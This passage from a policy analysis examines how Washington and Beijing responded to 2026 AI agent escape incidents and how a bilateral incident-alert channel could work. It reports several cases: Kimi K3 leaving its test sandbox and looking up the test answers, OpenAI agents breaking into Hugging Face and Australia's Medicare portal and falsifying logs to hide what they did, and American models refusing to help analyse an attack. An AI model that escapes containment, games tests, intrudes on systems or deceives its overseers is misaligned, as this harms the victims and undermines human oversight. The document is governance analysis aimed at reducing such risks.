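Australia has no frontier developer, so its government mainly learned from the Medicare breach that it needed protection. The United States and China both build frontier systems. When an American agent breaks into a company, officials in Beijing learn that such agents can escape, which is a reason to slow down or to talk to Washington. They also learn that American agents can get past a real company's defences, and since Chinese agents may not yet be able to do this, that is a reason to catch up.

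Chernobyl created no such conflict, because the explosion did not make anyone want a Soviet reactor. The 2019 accident at Nyonoksa is a closer parallel, since American officials treated it partly as evidence about a missile Russia was developing.

### Three reasons to race

A government may blame a rival's incident on incompetence. If officials believe that only careless laboratories lose control of their agents, and that their own laboratories are careful, they will see no reason to slow down.

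Each government may also see an opportunity if its rival pauses to repair its safeguards, because the pause would give it time to catch up or pull further ahead. Each will expect the other to exploit a pause in the same way. On 13 September 2026, President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

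The incident may also make the system look more valuable. An agent that can break into a company by accident could presumably be directed to do so, so a rival's intelligence service will want one like it, or at least defences against it. Building those defences may require a comparable model.

A simple model shows how this attraction can outweigh the fear. Two states each decide whether to slow down or carry on. *L* is what a state gains, and its rival loses, if it carries on while the other slows. *r* is the harm that each state can expect to cause to both of them by carrying on. The results for one state are:

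| | The rival slows | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| This state slows | 0 | −L − r |
| This state carries on | L − r | −2r |

A selfish state carries on whenever L is greater than r, whatever its rival does. With L = 5 and r = 2, both carry on and each ends up at −4. Suppose an agent then escapes and both governments raise their estimate of r to 6. If L stays at 5, both slow down without any agreement. But if they also conclude from the escape that the technology is more powerful than they thought, L might rise to 8. Both then carry on and end up at −12. Slowing down together would now leave each of them 12 better off, compared with 4 before the escape, but neither will slow down alone.

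The numbers are invented, and real governments will not agree on r. A government that blames the incident on foreign incompetence will estimate the harm from its own laboratories at close to zero, so it will keep developing AI however frightening the incident was.

### Three reasons to talk

Fear of being harmed by an escaped system gives rivals a reason to talk, because neither can protect itself by supervising only its own companies. Governments may also fear misreading an accident as an attack. The players in RAND's exercises wanted a back channel to Beijing, and Bessent has defended the new dialogue partly as a way to prevent misunderstanding.

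Both fears can lead to an exchange of warnings, which doesn't reduce either state's lead. But in the model, a government that wants to slow down without falling behind needs a deal that prevents either state from carrying on while the other slows. Each would want to check that the other was complying.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a global slowdown on 12 September. He predicted that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that pacing development globally would require cooperation with China, but he also called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. To Beijing, this looked like a request to slow down while staying behind. Global Times called the essay a "Cold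 War playbook". On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

According to The Korea Times, Guo was answering a question about the essay, not about any incident. His remark is therefore poor evidence that Beijing dismisses the danger of agents escaping. It is better evidence that a proposal to slow down will fail if it also locks in who stays ahead.

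### Who lost control of Kimi K3?

The best-known escape by a Chinese model happened on an American company's test system. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity startup Frontier Security disclosed that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, had got onto the internet during a test of its skill at defending computers.

Accounts differ on who ran the test. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) refers to a British government testing environment. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), a machine-written entry in an AI incident database, places the test in the UK. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September, describes the sandbox as the British AI Security Institute's.

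Frontier, not the British government, ran the test. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, explains that Frontier built the environment with Inspect, free software that the British institute publishes. Frontier said it had found a leak in the sandbox. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring the software. Both accept that Frontier was in charge of the test, but they disagree about who should have closed the gap.

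Kimi K3 found that it could reach the internet, downloaded the test's official files and looked up the answers. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) points out that it attacked nobody. The event still narrowly meets the definition of a loss-of-control incident, because Frontier had not meant to allow internet access and did not stop the model in time. If Frontier's machines were in the United States, both China and the United States are originating states. There is no obvious affected state.

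Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, saw the cheating as a sign that Kimi K3 lacks internal guardrails. But Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports that Frontier's researchers also expected other strong models with similar access to find the same shortcut. If they are right, the escape reveals little about Chinese models in particular. Finding out whether Kimi K3 is unusually prone to such cheating would require testing several models in the same faulty sandbox.

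Frontier's other worry is more convincing. The American models that escaped were either unreleased or running with lowered safeguards, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3. Singer called it "a very good hacking model". Independent testing supports only part of that description. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested Kimi K3 separately and published their results on 23 July, two weeks before Frontier's disclosure. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, but that it was well behind the best American models:

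| Test | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed simulated attacks | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of a target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the table compares skill rather than restraint. They also warned that the simulated company had no active defenders.

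Washington therefore already knew roughly how capable Kimi K3 was, and learned almost nothing about Chinese capabilities from the escape. Beijing could learn more in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because one of the models involved was unreleased and Chinese officials could not download and test it. The victim was also a real company with staff and alarms. An escape by a secret model can be a rival's first solid evidence of what that model can do. If both countries' best models were open, escapes would reveal less about a rival's capabilities and so give each country less reason to race, although criminals could use the models too.

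### How each side spoke of the other's incidents

Two days after OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, published a Japanese-language article about the break-in. Its headline, *前代未聞のAI暴走事故！ 中国製AIが事態の収拾に一役* (2026), means "Unprecedented runaway AI accident! Chinese AI helps bring the situation under control." The article opens by comparing the event to *The Terminator*.

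The claim about the Chinese AI has a factual basis. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, recounts that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with American models. These refused the material because their guardrails could not distinguish investigating an attack from launching one. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.AI. Sherman concludes that Washington should stop sorting models into good and bad by country of origin, since a ban on Chinese models would have left an American company less able to defend itself. He also accepts that Chinese models could contain back doors, so he argues for judging each use separately.

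American officials did not follow his advice. In September they accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale copying. The National Law Review lists Z.AI among the six.

Washington's complaints about Moonshot came before Kimi K3's escape and were also about copying. On 22 July US officials accused the company of *distilling* Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training it on Fable 5's outputs. *China urges US to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies* (Arain, 2026) reports that Bessent warned of sanctions and that China's commerce ministry called the American threats a "typical form of AI hegemony". Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* adds that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. Moonshot had not answered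 these charges.

When the escape became public in August, it added to an existing American argument over whether to restrict open models. No US official is publicly known to have called it an attack or demanded an explanation from Beijing, which is unsurprising given that an American firm had run the test and nobody was hurt.

Both governments thus said more about the power of the other side's models than about accidents involving those models. The clearest Chinese example is an article that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He said that some countries and organisations could now find security flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this seriously endangered China's critical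 infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. Nor did he name GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had identified as one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

In this warning, Chen comes close to treating the technology itself as a hostile act, but does not treat any incident as one. Western governments had given similar warnings. Martin notes that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months.

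In November, Bessent made the equivalent American claim, that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models. It has the same weakness, because who built a model often has little to do with who is using it. Days before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude, an American model, to look for flaws in security software.

### Beijing plans for escape and for speed

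China's official concern about loss of control is older than the incidents. The Straits Times traces it through several documents:

- A safety framework of September 2024, issued under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator, stated that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and compete with people for control.
- In September 2025 the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle.
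- Joint guidelines of May 2026 told developers of agents to get better at discovering and blocking improper behaviour and recovering from it. They also said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

President Xi said at a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control". *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates the speech to 17 July. OpenAI had not yet discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, so Xi can hardly have been responding to an accident at an American laboratory.

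A third version of the framework came out on 14 September 2026, a day after Chen's article. It focuses on agents and on robots and other AI with a physical body, and lists loss of control as a core risk. It also describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether this could outrun human control. The incidents may have influenced the new version, but the earlier versions had also come out in September, and officials had already turned their attention to agents in May. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* mentions that the regulator also released the framework in English, evidently for Western readers.

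This is guidance, not law. China does have binding rules for AI services open to the public, which must pass a security review and register before launch. The same incident at a Chinese laboratory, involving a model that nobody outside the laboratory had used, might therefore fall largely outside those rules.

Chen's article also shows how Beijing ranks its worries. His first concern was that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread political rumours, and he called AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers. In a translation by Cowhig (2026), he describes innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that he did not mention the American calls to slow down. According to an AFP report in Shorouk News, he cited the war between the United States and Iran as proof that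 the more technologically advanced side now has the advantage on the battlefield. He treated American AI capabilities as a reason for China to become self-reliant in key technologies, including the advanced chips that AI training requires.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the kind of risk that American developers were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance.

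Xu's reasoning has some merit. People understand a danger better once they have experienced it, and a government whose laboratories have never lost control of a powerful agent may not take the problem seriously. But by this reasoning, every frightening American incident is a reason for China to accelerate, since each one suggests that American laboratories have reached a level that Chinese ones have not. Xu spoke for Huawei, not the government, and Huawei would profit from faster development because it makes AI chips.

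His premise is also doubtful, because Tencent's agents and Kimi K3 had already gone beyond what their operators intended. Catherine Thorbecke, who quotes Xu in her Korea Times column, cites a warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", from a paper co-authored by the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along in building AI that improves itself than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

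### Washington talks and tightens

Trump was still reluctant to add new guardrails when he agreed to the alert system with Xi in September, according to The Straits Times. The Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment at most.

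Trump later said "I don't mind guardrails". This was a change of tone, but he committed himself to nothing by saying it.

Bessent was more specific in his speech of 10 November, saying that the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This would go beyond the alert channel, which is only for reporting incidents, because each side would help the other prevent them. He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

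Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. A Chinese developer that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one in another country. Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The rule came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* lists Bessent's Treasury and the State Department among the agencies that helped draft the latest curbs, so one of the agencies behind the curbs was also promoting the dialogue.

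An American official could defend this combination by arguing that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, so chip controls make the world safer and could also make it safe for the United States to slow down. Amodei's essay relied on similar reasoning. In the model, controls that held back the rival would reduce what the United States lost by slowing on its own. But the official's defense works only if the United States then slows down, and the government announced no slowdown.

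Beijing threatened countermeasures over the rule, but the talks went ahead and it gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. According to the Chinese account of the meeting on 19 November, both sides promised more cooperation on AI, and Xi again called for AI to remain under human control. Washington had not yet published its own account. Beijing had other reasons to stay friendly, including a trade truce due to expire on 10 January, so concern about tariffs may explain the promise as much as fear of rogue agents does.

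### What the incidents changed

Much of what the two governments did after July continued something that they were already doing:

| Subject | Before the July incidents | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese guidance on loss of control | Frameworks of 2024 and 2025, guidelines on agents in May 2026 | Third framework in September |
| American charges of copying | White House accusation in April | Accusation against Moonshot in July, advisory in September |
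| American chip controls | Limits on exports to China | Limits on remote access in November |
| Talks between the governments | Apparently an agreement to discuss AI | Alert system agreed in September |

American officials accused Moonshot one day after OpenAI's disclosure, but the timing alone is a poor guide to whether they were trying to change the subject. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 only six days before the accusation, and the White House had made the same charge in April, three months earlier (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*).

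The entry on earlier talks is less certain. China's commerce ministry said on 9 September that the two presidents had already agreed to a dialogue on AI. They had last met in Beijing in May, so they probably agreed to this before any of the July incidents.

Friendly language is also a poor sign of change. In Global Times' *AI is not the exclusive domain of major powers* (2026), foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said in early June that AI should not become a tool for confrontation. *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), also in Global Times, reports that on 9 September she called for more cooperation while rejecting the American charges of copying. She would probably have said much the same if no agent had escaped.

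The alert system and the White House accord are the outcomes most likely to have resulted from the incidents. The alert system fits the fears of being hit and of misreading an accident. Nothing comparable has come of the wish to slow down together. There is also little evidence that the incidents made either government race harder, because both were already racing. Chen's article and Xu's remark show how officials and executives can use an American capability or accident to argue for speed, but they do not show that China spent more or trained faster as a result.

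Beijing has mostly described loss of control as a shared danger, which fits its guidance on agents. It has also voiced suspicion of American power, which fits its drive for self-reliance in chips. In Washington, Bessent has described loss of control as a shared danger too, and the alert system fits that view. But he has also come close to treating it as a state's failure by blaming Chinese models for attacks. The chip rule fits this second view, though it fits ordinary competition just as well, and the United States would probably have kept tightening its controls anyway. Neither government has publicly treated an escape by one of the other country's AI systems as an attack.

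At the Tokyo summit in 1986, governments accepted that fallout from any country could reach them, but not that their own reactors might explode. Washington and Beijing have gone a little further on AI. China's frameworks apply to Chinese developers, and American agencies have published practices for incidents in which an agent acts without anyone's orders. Both governments therefore acknowledge that their own systems might escape, but neither has concluded that it should build them more slowly.

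## Notification and assistance for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they published almost nothing about how the warnings would work. They still have to decide which incidents count, how quickly a government must report them, and who will receive the reports.

### What the two governments agreed

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system on 20 September, when he met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that each government would tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen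 that issue.

Both governments had agreed to a channel by the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. The two passages on AI, reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, so officials had evidently settled the text together. Each has one sentence on the channel. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but the Chinese version uses "AI".

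China's commerce ministry said that He and Bessent lead the AI dialogue within the two countries' existing trade talks and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men therefore have the authority to act, but the dialogue could stall if the trade talks collapse. A column in Jewish World Review argues that, for this reason, talks on AI risk must stay separate from the economic contest. The militaries may get their own channel, since China's foreign ministry said that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

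Neither text defines an incident. In September Bessent spoke of national security events, but in his 10 November speech he spoke only of "serious incidents", as The Straits Times reported. He still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, so it was probably not yet working.

### Did Shenzhen produce "minimum guardrails"?

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. No known official text supports this. The phrase seems to come from Trump's remark that safeguards, at least minimal ones, would be a good thing. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem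 Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

According to the Chinese account, which Global Times took from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI risks. The account mentions neither guardrails nor the incident channel. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared just after the summit.

Trump went further in Washington on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them. On the same day, Bessent claimed a more specific result, that no major military operation should go ahead on an AI system's decision alone. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry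 spoke only of keeping AI under human control and did not mention military systems.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for AI incidents |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump promises joint ones, undefined | Not mentioned |
| Human control (November) | Bessent applies it to major military operations | A general principle |

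The channel is the only item in the table that both governments have confirmed in nearly the same words. Their next chance to add to it is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December (dates from TASR, *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami*, 2026).

### Which incidents should count?

The experts VOA interviewed about the channel focused on different kinds of incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

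Triolo's trigger would cover far more incidents than Chan's. Sisson's first category is broader still, because a system can behave unexpectedly in a laboratory without affecting anyone else's computers. Her second category probably needs separate treatment, because a government carrying out an attack will not report it, although it may be willing to warn a rival about criminals or terrorists.

The OpenAI agents' break-ins at Hugging Face and at Australia's Medicare portal show how much this choice matters. This example assumes that a government must send a notice within 24 hours of the developer learning what happened, and that the developer tells its government at once. "Harm" means damage to people, property or services.

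| Trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Harm abroad | Probably no notice | Probably no notice |
| Unauthorised access abroad | By 21 July, if any of the systems or accounts belonged to people abroad | By 13 August |
| Loss of control anywhere | Late May for the first escape, and again by 21 July | By 13 August |

*Harm abroad* would not have triggered notification in either case. Hugging Face is an American company, and there is no public evidence that the break-in damaged anyone in another country. In Australia, the agent read some files and left a small one behind. A government using this trigger would not have reported an incident that Australia's prime minister considered serious enough to announce himself.

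The *unauthorised access abroad* trigger works much better for the Medicare incident. OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, so the Australian government would have learned of it four weeks before the company's email arrived. The trigger would have made almost no difference in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and told the public the next day.

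Only the trigger *loss of control anywhere* would have produced a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The warning might have led an official to ask whether the tests should continue. But no deadline can start until somebody recognises an incident, and OpenAI's staff explained away the alarm in June.

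It is also the only one of the three under which Beijing would clearly have received anything, since neither case is known to have involved a Chinese system. This is a good reason to expect Washington to resist it. China would have learned from a notice in May that an unreleased American model could get out of its test environment.

By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. If all of them had been abroad and each had required a separate notice, Washington would have sent more than one notice a day since late July, and the officials receiving them would soon have stopped reading them carefully.

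A tiered rule would deal with most of these problems:

- A government sends a notice immediately if a system is still running outside its operator's control, if someone has copied a frontier model's weights, or if an agent has disrupted an essential service abroad.
- It sends a notice within a day or so if an agent has entered foreign systems but has stopped.
- It reports escapes that stayed inside a developer's own network in a periodic summary, without naming the model.

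Rivals might accept the last tier, although it gives up the May warning in its full form. Officials could sort cases with a short checklist like the one in the health regulations, leaving them less room to argue that an incident fell below some undefined level of significance. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the September summit, similarly proposed that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

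### Sending the message and answering it

A first notice can be short. The recipient needs to know which of its systems the agent entered, when, whether the agent is still active, what traces to look for, and whom to call. The agent's instructions, the model's weights and a full explanation can come later or not at all. OpenAI's excuse for warning Australia late was that it was still establishing the facts. A form with a box for "not yet known" would remove that excuse.

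The sender should label the first notice as provisional, because early conclusions can be wrong. If a government names the wrong company, or says an agent has stopped when it hasn't, other governments will take its next warning less seriously.

Who decides to send a notice also affects how fast it goes out. If every notice needs a minister's approval, someone will ask whether it could wait until after an election or a summit. A duty officer with written criteria is likely to be faster. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Sisson thought that an incident affecting the command and control of nuclear weapons, or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach the two leaders. These views are compatible, since technical staff can handle ordinary cases and refer the worst ones to the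 leaders.

The obvious American candidate to handle incident notifications is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, including Kimi K3. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports to China, so Chinese officials might hesitate to tell it about a weakness. The national association that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes is a network of research bodies and, unlike the country's cyberspace regulator, could not order a company to hand over its logs.

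Protecting secrets is harder, because a notice can reveal what a model can do, how the developer monitors it and which security flaw the agent exploited. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could promise not to publish notices or use them as grounds for sanctions, but such a promise is hard to enforce. Intelligence services will also retain what they read, so sending less information is safer than relying on the recipient's discretion.

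Victims should also be able to use the channel to ask whose AI system attacked them. In July 2026 Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in, and OpenAI identified them as its own only when its investigators compared credentials. If a victim could send such evidence to every frontier developer through its government, and developers had to check it and reply, the search might take a day or two. A denial would also be useful, though less so from a developer nobody can audit.

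Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body in which the two countries would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries discuss dangerous encounters at sea, and argue that such dialogues last if the meetings are regular and the scope is narrow. But the two countries' existing lines of communication have a mixed record. Beijing suspended talks under the 1998 agreement in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

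The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, holds that equipment alone is not enough, and this history supports that view. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The institute also has a project to build a resilient global communications system, which could help if agents had compromised ordinary networks. Routine test messages would be an easy way to form the habit. They would also show whether staff check the inbox only once a day, which was one of the problems in Canberra.

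### What governments hear from their companies

A private developer usually learns of an incident before its government does, and the government can't notify anyone until it knows. Triolo therefore thinks that before the two countries can agree on when to notify each other, both need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote directly to the Australian agency, and it is unclear when the US government found out. Direct contact is faster than going through two governments, so a good rule would require the developer to tell the victim and the developer's own government at the same time.

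The existing duties differ a great deal:

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Main incidents covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency services office | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
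| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | Similar to California's | 72 hours |
| US federal law | No general duty for AI developers | None | None |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators, to regulators or the police | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most others |

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to five days for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, to 15 days for some other harms. But reading a few files on a statistics portal probably would not count as a serious incident under the Act. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty extends to a model that a company never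 puts on the European market, such as one of the models in the Hugging Face attack.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A catastrophic risk under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The Medicare break-in falls far short of both thresholds. The Hugging Face attack might count under the clause on deception, since agents falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to VOA. That clause also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could have disputed whether it applied. If it did apply, the report would have been due by 4 August. California exempts these reports from public records requests, so outsiders may never learn whether a company has filed one.

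The largest gap in federal reporting rules concerns the AI developer. A 2022 law directed the US cybersecurity agency to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but this puts the duty on the victim, which has to notice the intrusion first, and Australia might never have noticed its own. California may share its reports with the federal government, but this would be a clumsy way for Washington to learn of an incident it had promised to report to Beijing.

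Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in ThePrint that China's government has expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulates its most advanced models. China has a self-interested reason to raise this, but also a practical one, because it would be relying on American companies for its warnings.

China's deadlines are much shorter. Its incident rules took effect in November 2025. Its 2025 national emergency plan also mentions AI security, and a standards committee has published guidance on responding to incidents in generative AI services. But the regulator wrote the incident rules mainly for networks that are attacked or develop a fault. The rules would require a hacked Chinese hospital to report quickly, but it is less clear that they would require a Chinese laboratory to report that its agent had hacked a hospital abroad. Short deadlines can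 also encourage a company to decide that an incident is too minor to report.

None of these laws generally requires the authority that receives a report to warn a foreign government. American and Chinese officials could therefore know about an incident, comply with every domestic rule and still not tell the other government. The bilateral channel is meant to close that gap, but the United States has little in place to support it yet.

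### Helping a rival

A warning tells another government that it has a problem. Assistance helps to solve it, and raises different worries.

*Sharing indicators* is the easiest form. These are the traces that let a defender find an intruder, such as the internet addresses it used, the fingerprints of its files and the accounts it took over. Samm Sacks of New America, another think tank, says in ThePrint that a channel in which both sides shared observations and jointly monitored incidents would be an important starting point. But a list of indicators shows what the sender can detect, and a hostile recipient could use that knowledge to make its own intrusions harder to find.

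*Cutting off computing power* may be the most valuable help if an agent has copied itself onto rented servers in another country. The developer can't switch those servers off, but that country's government can order the hosting company to do so. The government would want evidence first, because a rival could falsely report a runaway agent to get a legitimate business shut down. The hosting company should also copy the servers' logs before shutting them down, or investigators may lose the best record of what happened. The two governments could agree in advance on what evidence would be enough.

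*Model access for defenders* is the most contentious form of assistance. After the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model because American ones refused to analyse the attack. According to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Chinese officials worry that American firms will develop powerful cyber tools and deny them to China, while Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics remain exposed to them. If the United States offered temporary access during an emergency, that would address this fear, but a model used to find and repair flaws can also be used to exploit them. Washington restricts the chips that China could use to build such a model, so it is unlikely to hand over the model itself.

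The developer could instead run the model on its own machines and send back only the results. The Chinese victim would then have to give its network logs to an American company. Beijing would probably refuse unless the alternative was much worse.

Governments also refuse help because accepting it can look like an admission of weakness, and because the helpers learn how to navigate the systems they repair. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to Jewish World Review. Someone who believes this will see American engineers in a Chinese data centre as part of the same attempt. Kelly and Beall respond to such suspicion in *Ahead of Beijing* by arguing that making common cause on AI risks "is not a concession". This argument may persuade a government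 outside a crisis, but it doesn't settle whether to let a rival's engineers into a power company's network.

States that refuse official foreign help sometimes accept it from private experts. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet government declined official American aid but admitted Robert Gale, an American bone marrow specialist whose visit a businessman had arranged. Security companies and university researchers could provide similar help in an AI incident. They would still need permission from their own governments, since export rules may cover the tools they bring.

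### A convention for other states

The bilateral channel would not have helped Australia and would not help India. The main practical argument for a wider convention is that it would need far fewer lines. Linking 100 states directly to one another would take 4,950 lines, while linking each to a shared secretariat would take 100.

No government is publicly known to have put forward a draft. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He was expressing a preference about who should be in charge, with little detail on what states would have to do. A commentary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticises China for not publicly setting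 out a clear agenda for the bilateral talks, which it says leaves the United States to shape them.

A minimal convention could borrow its structure from the 1986 texts, with changes that suit AI:

1. States warn every state whose systems an AI agent has entered without authorisation.
2. They answer questions from a state that suspects an agent but has received no warning.
3. They require developers and operators on their territory to report such incidents to them.
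4. They keep contact points that answer at any hour.
5. On request, they preserve logs and help to stop agents running on their territory.

The second and third duties are the important additions, because a victim may not know where an agent came from and the government of the country it came from may not know that it got out. The fourth has a precedent in the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, whose parties already keep contact points open around the clock and can ask one another to preserve computer data. China has not joined that convention, although the United States has. The convention also deals with crime, so it is poorly suited to break-ins that nobody intended.

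*Washington's opposition* to global AI regulation is the most immediate obstacle. Euronews reported it on the day of the Shenzhen meeting in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A duty to report incidents wouldn't control what companies build, and Trump has already accepted something similar with China. But the third duty would require a federal reporting law, and American officials may see a UN secretariat as the first step towards the regulation they reject.

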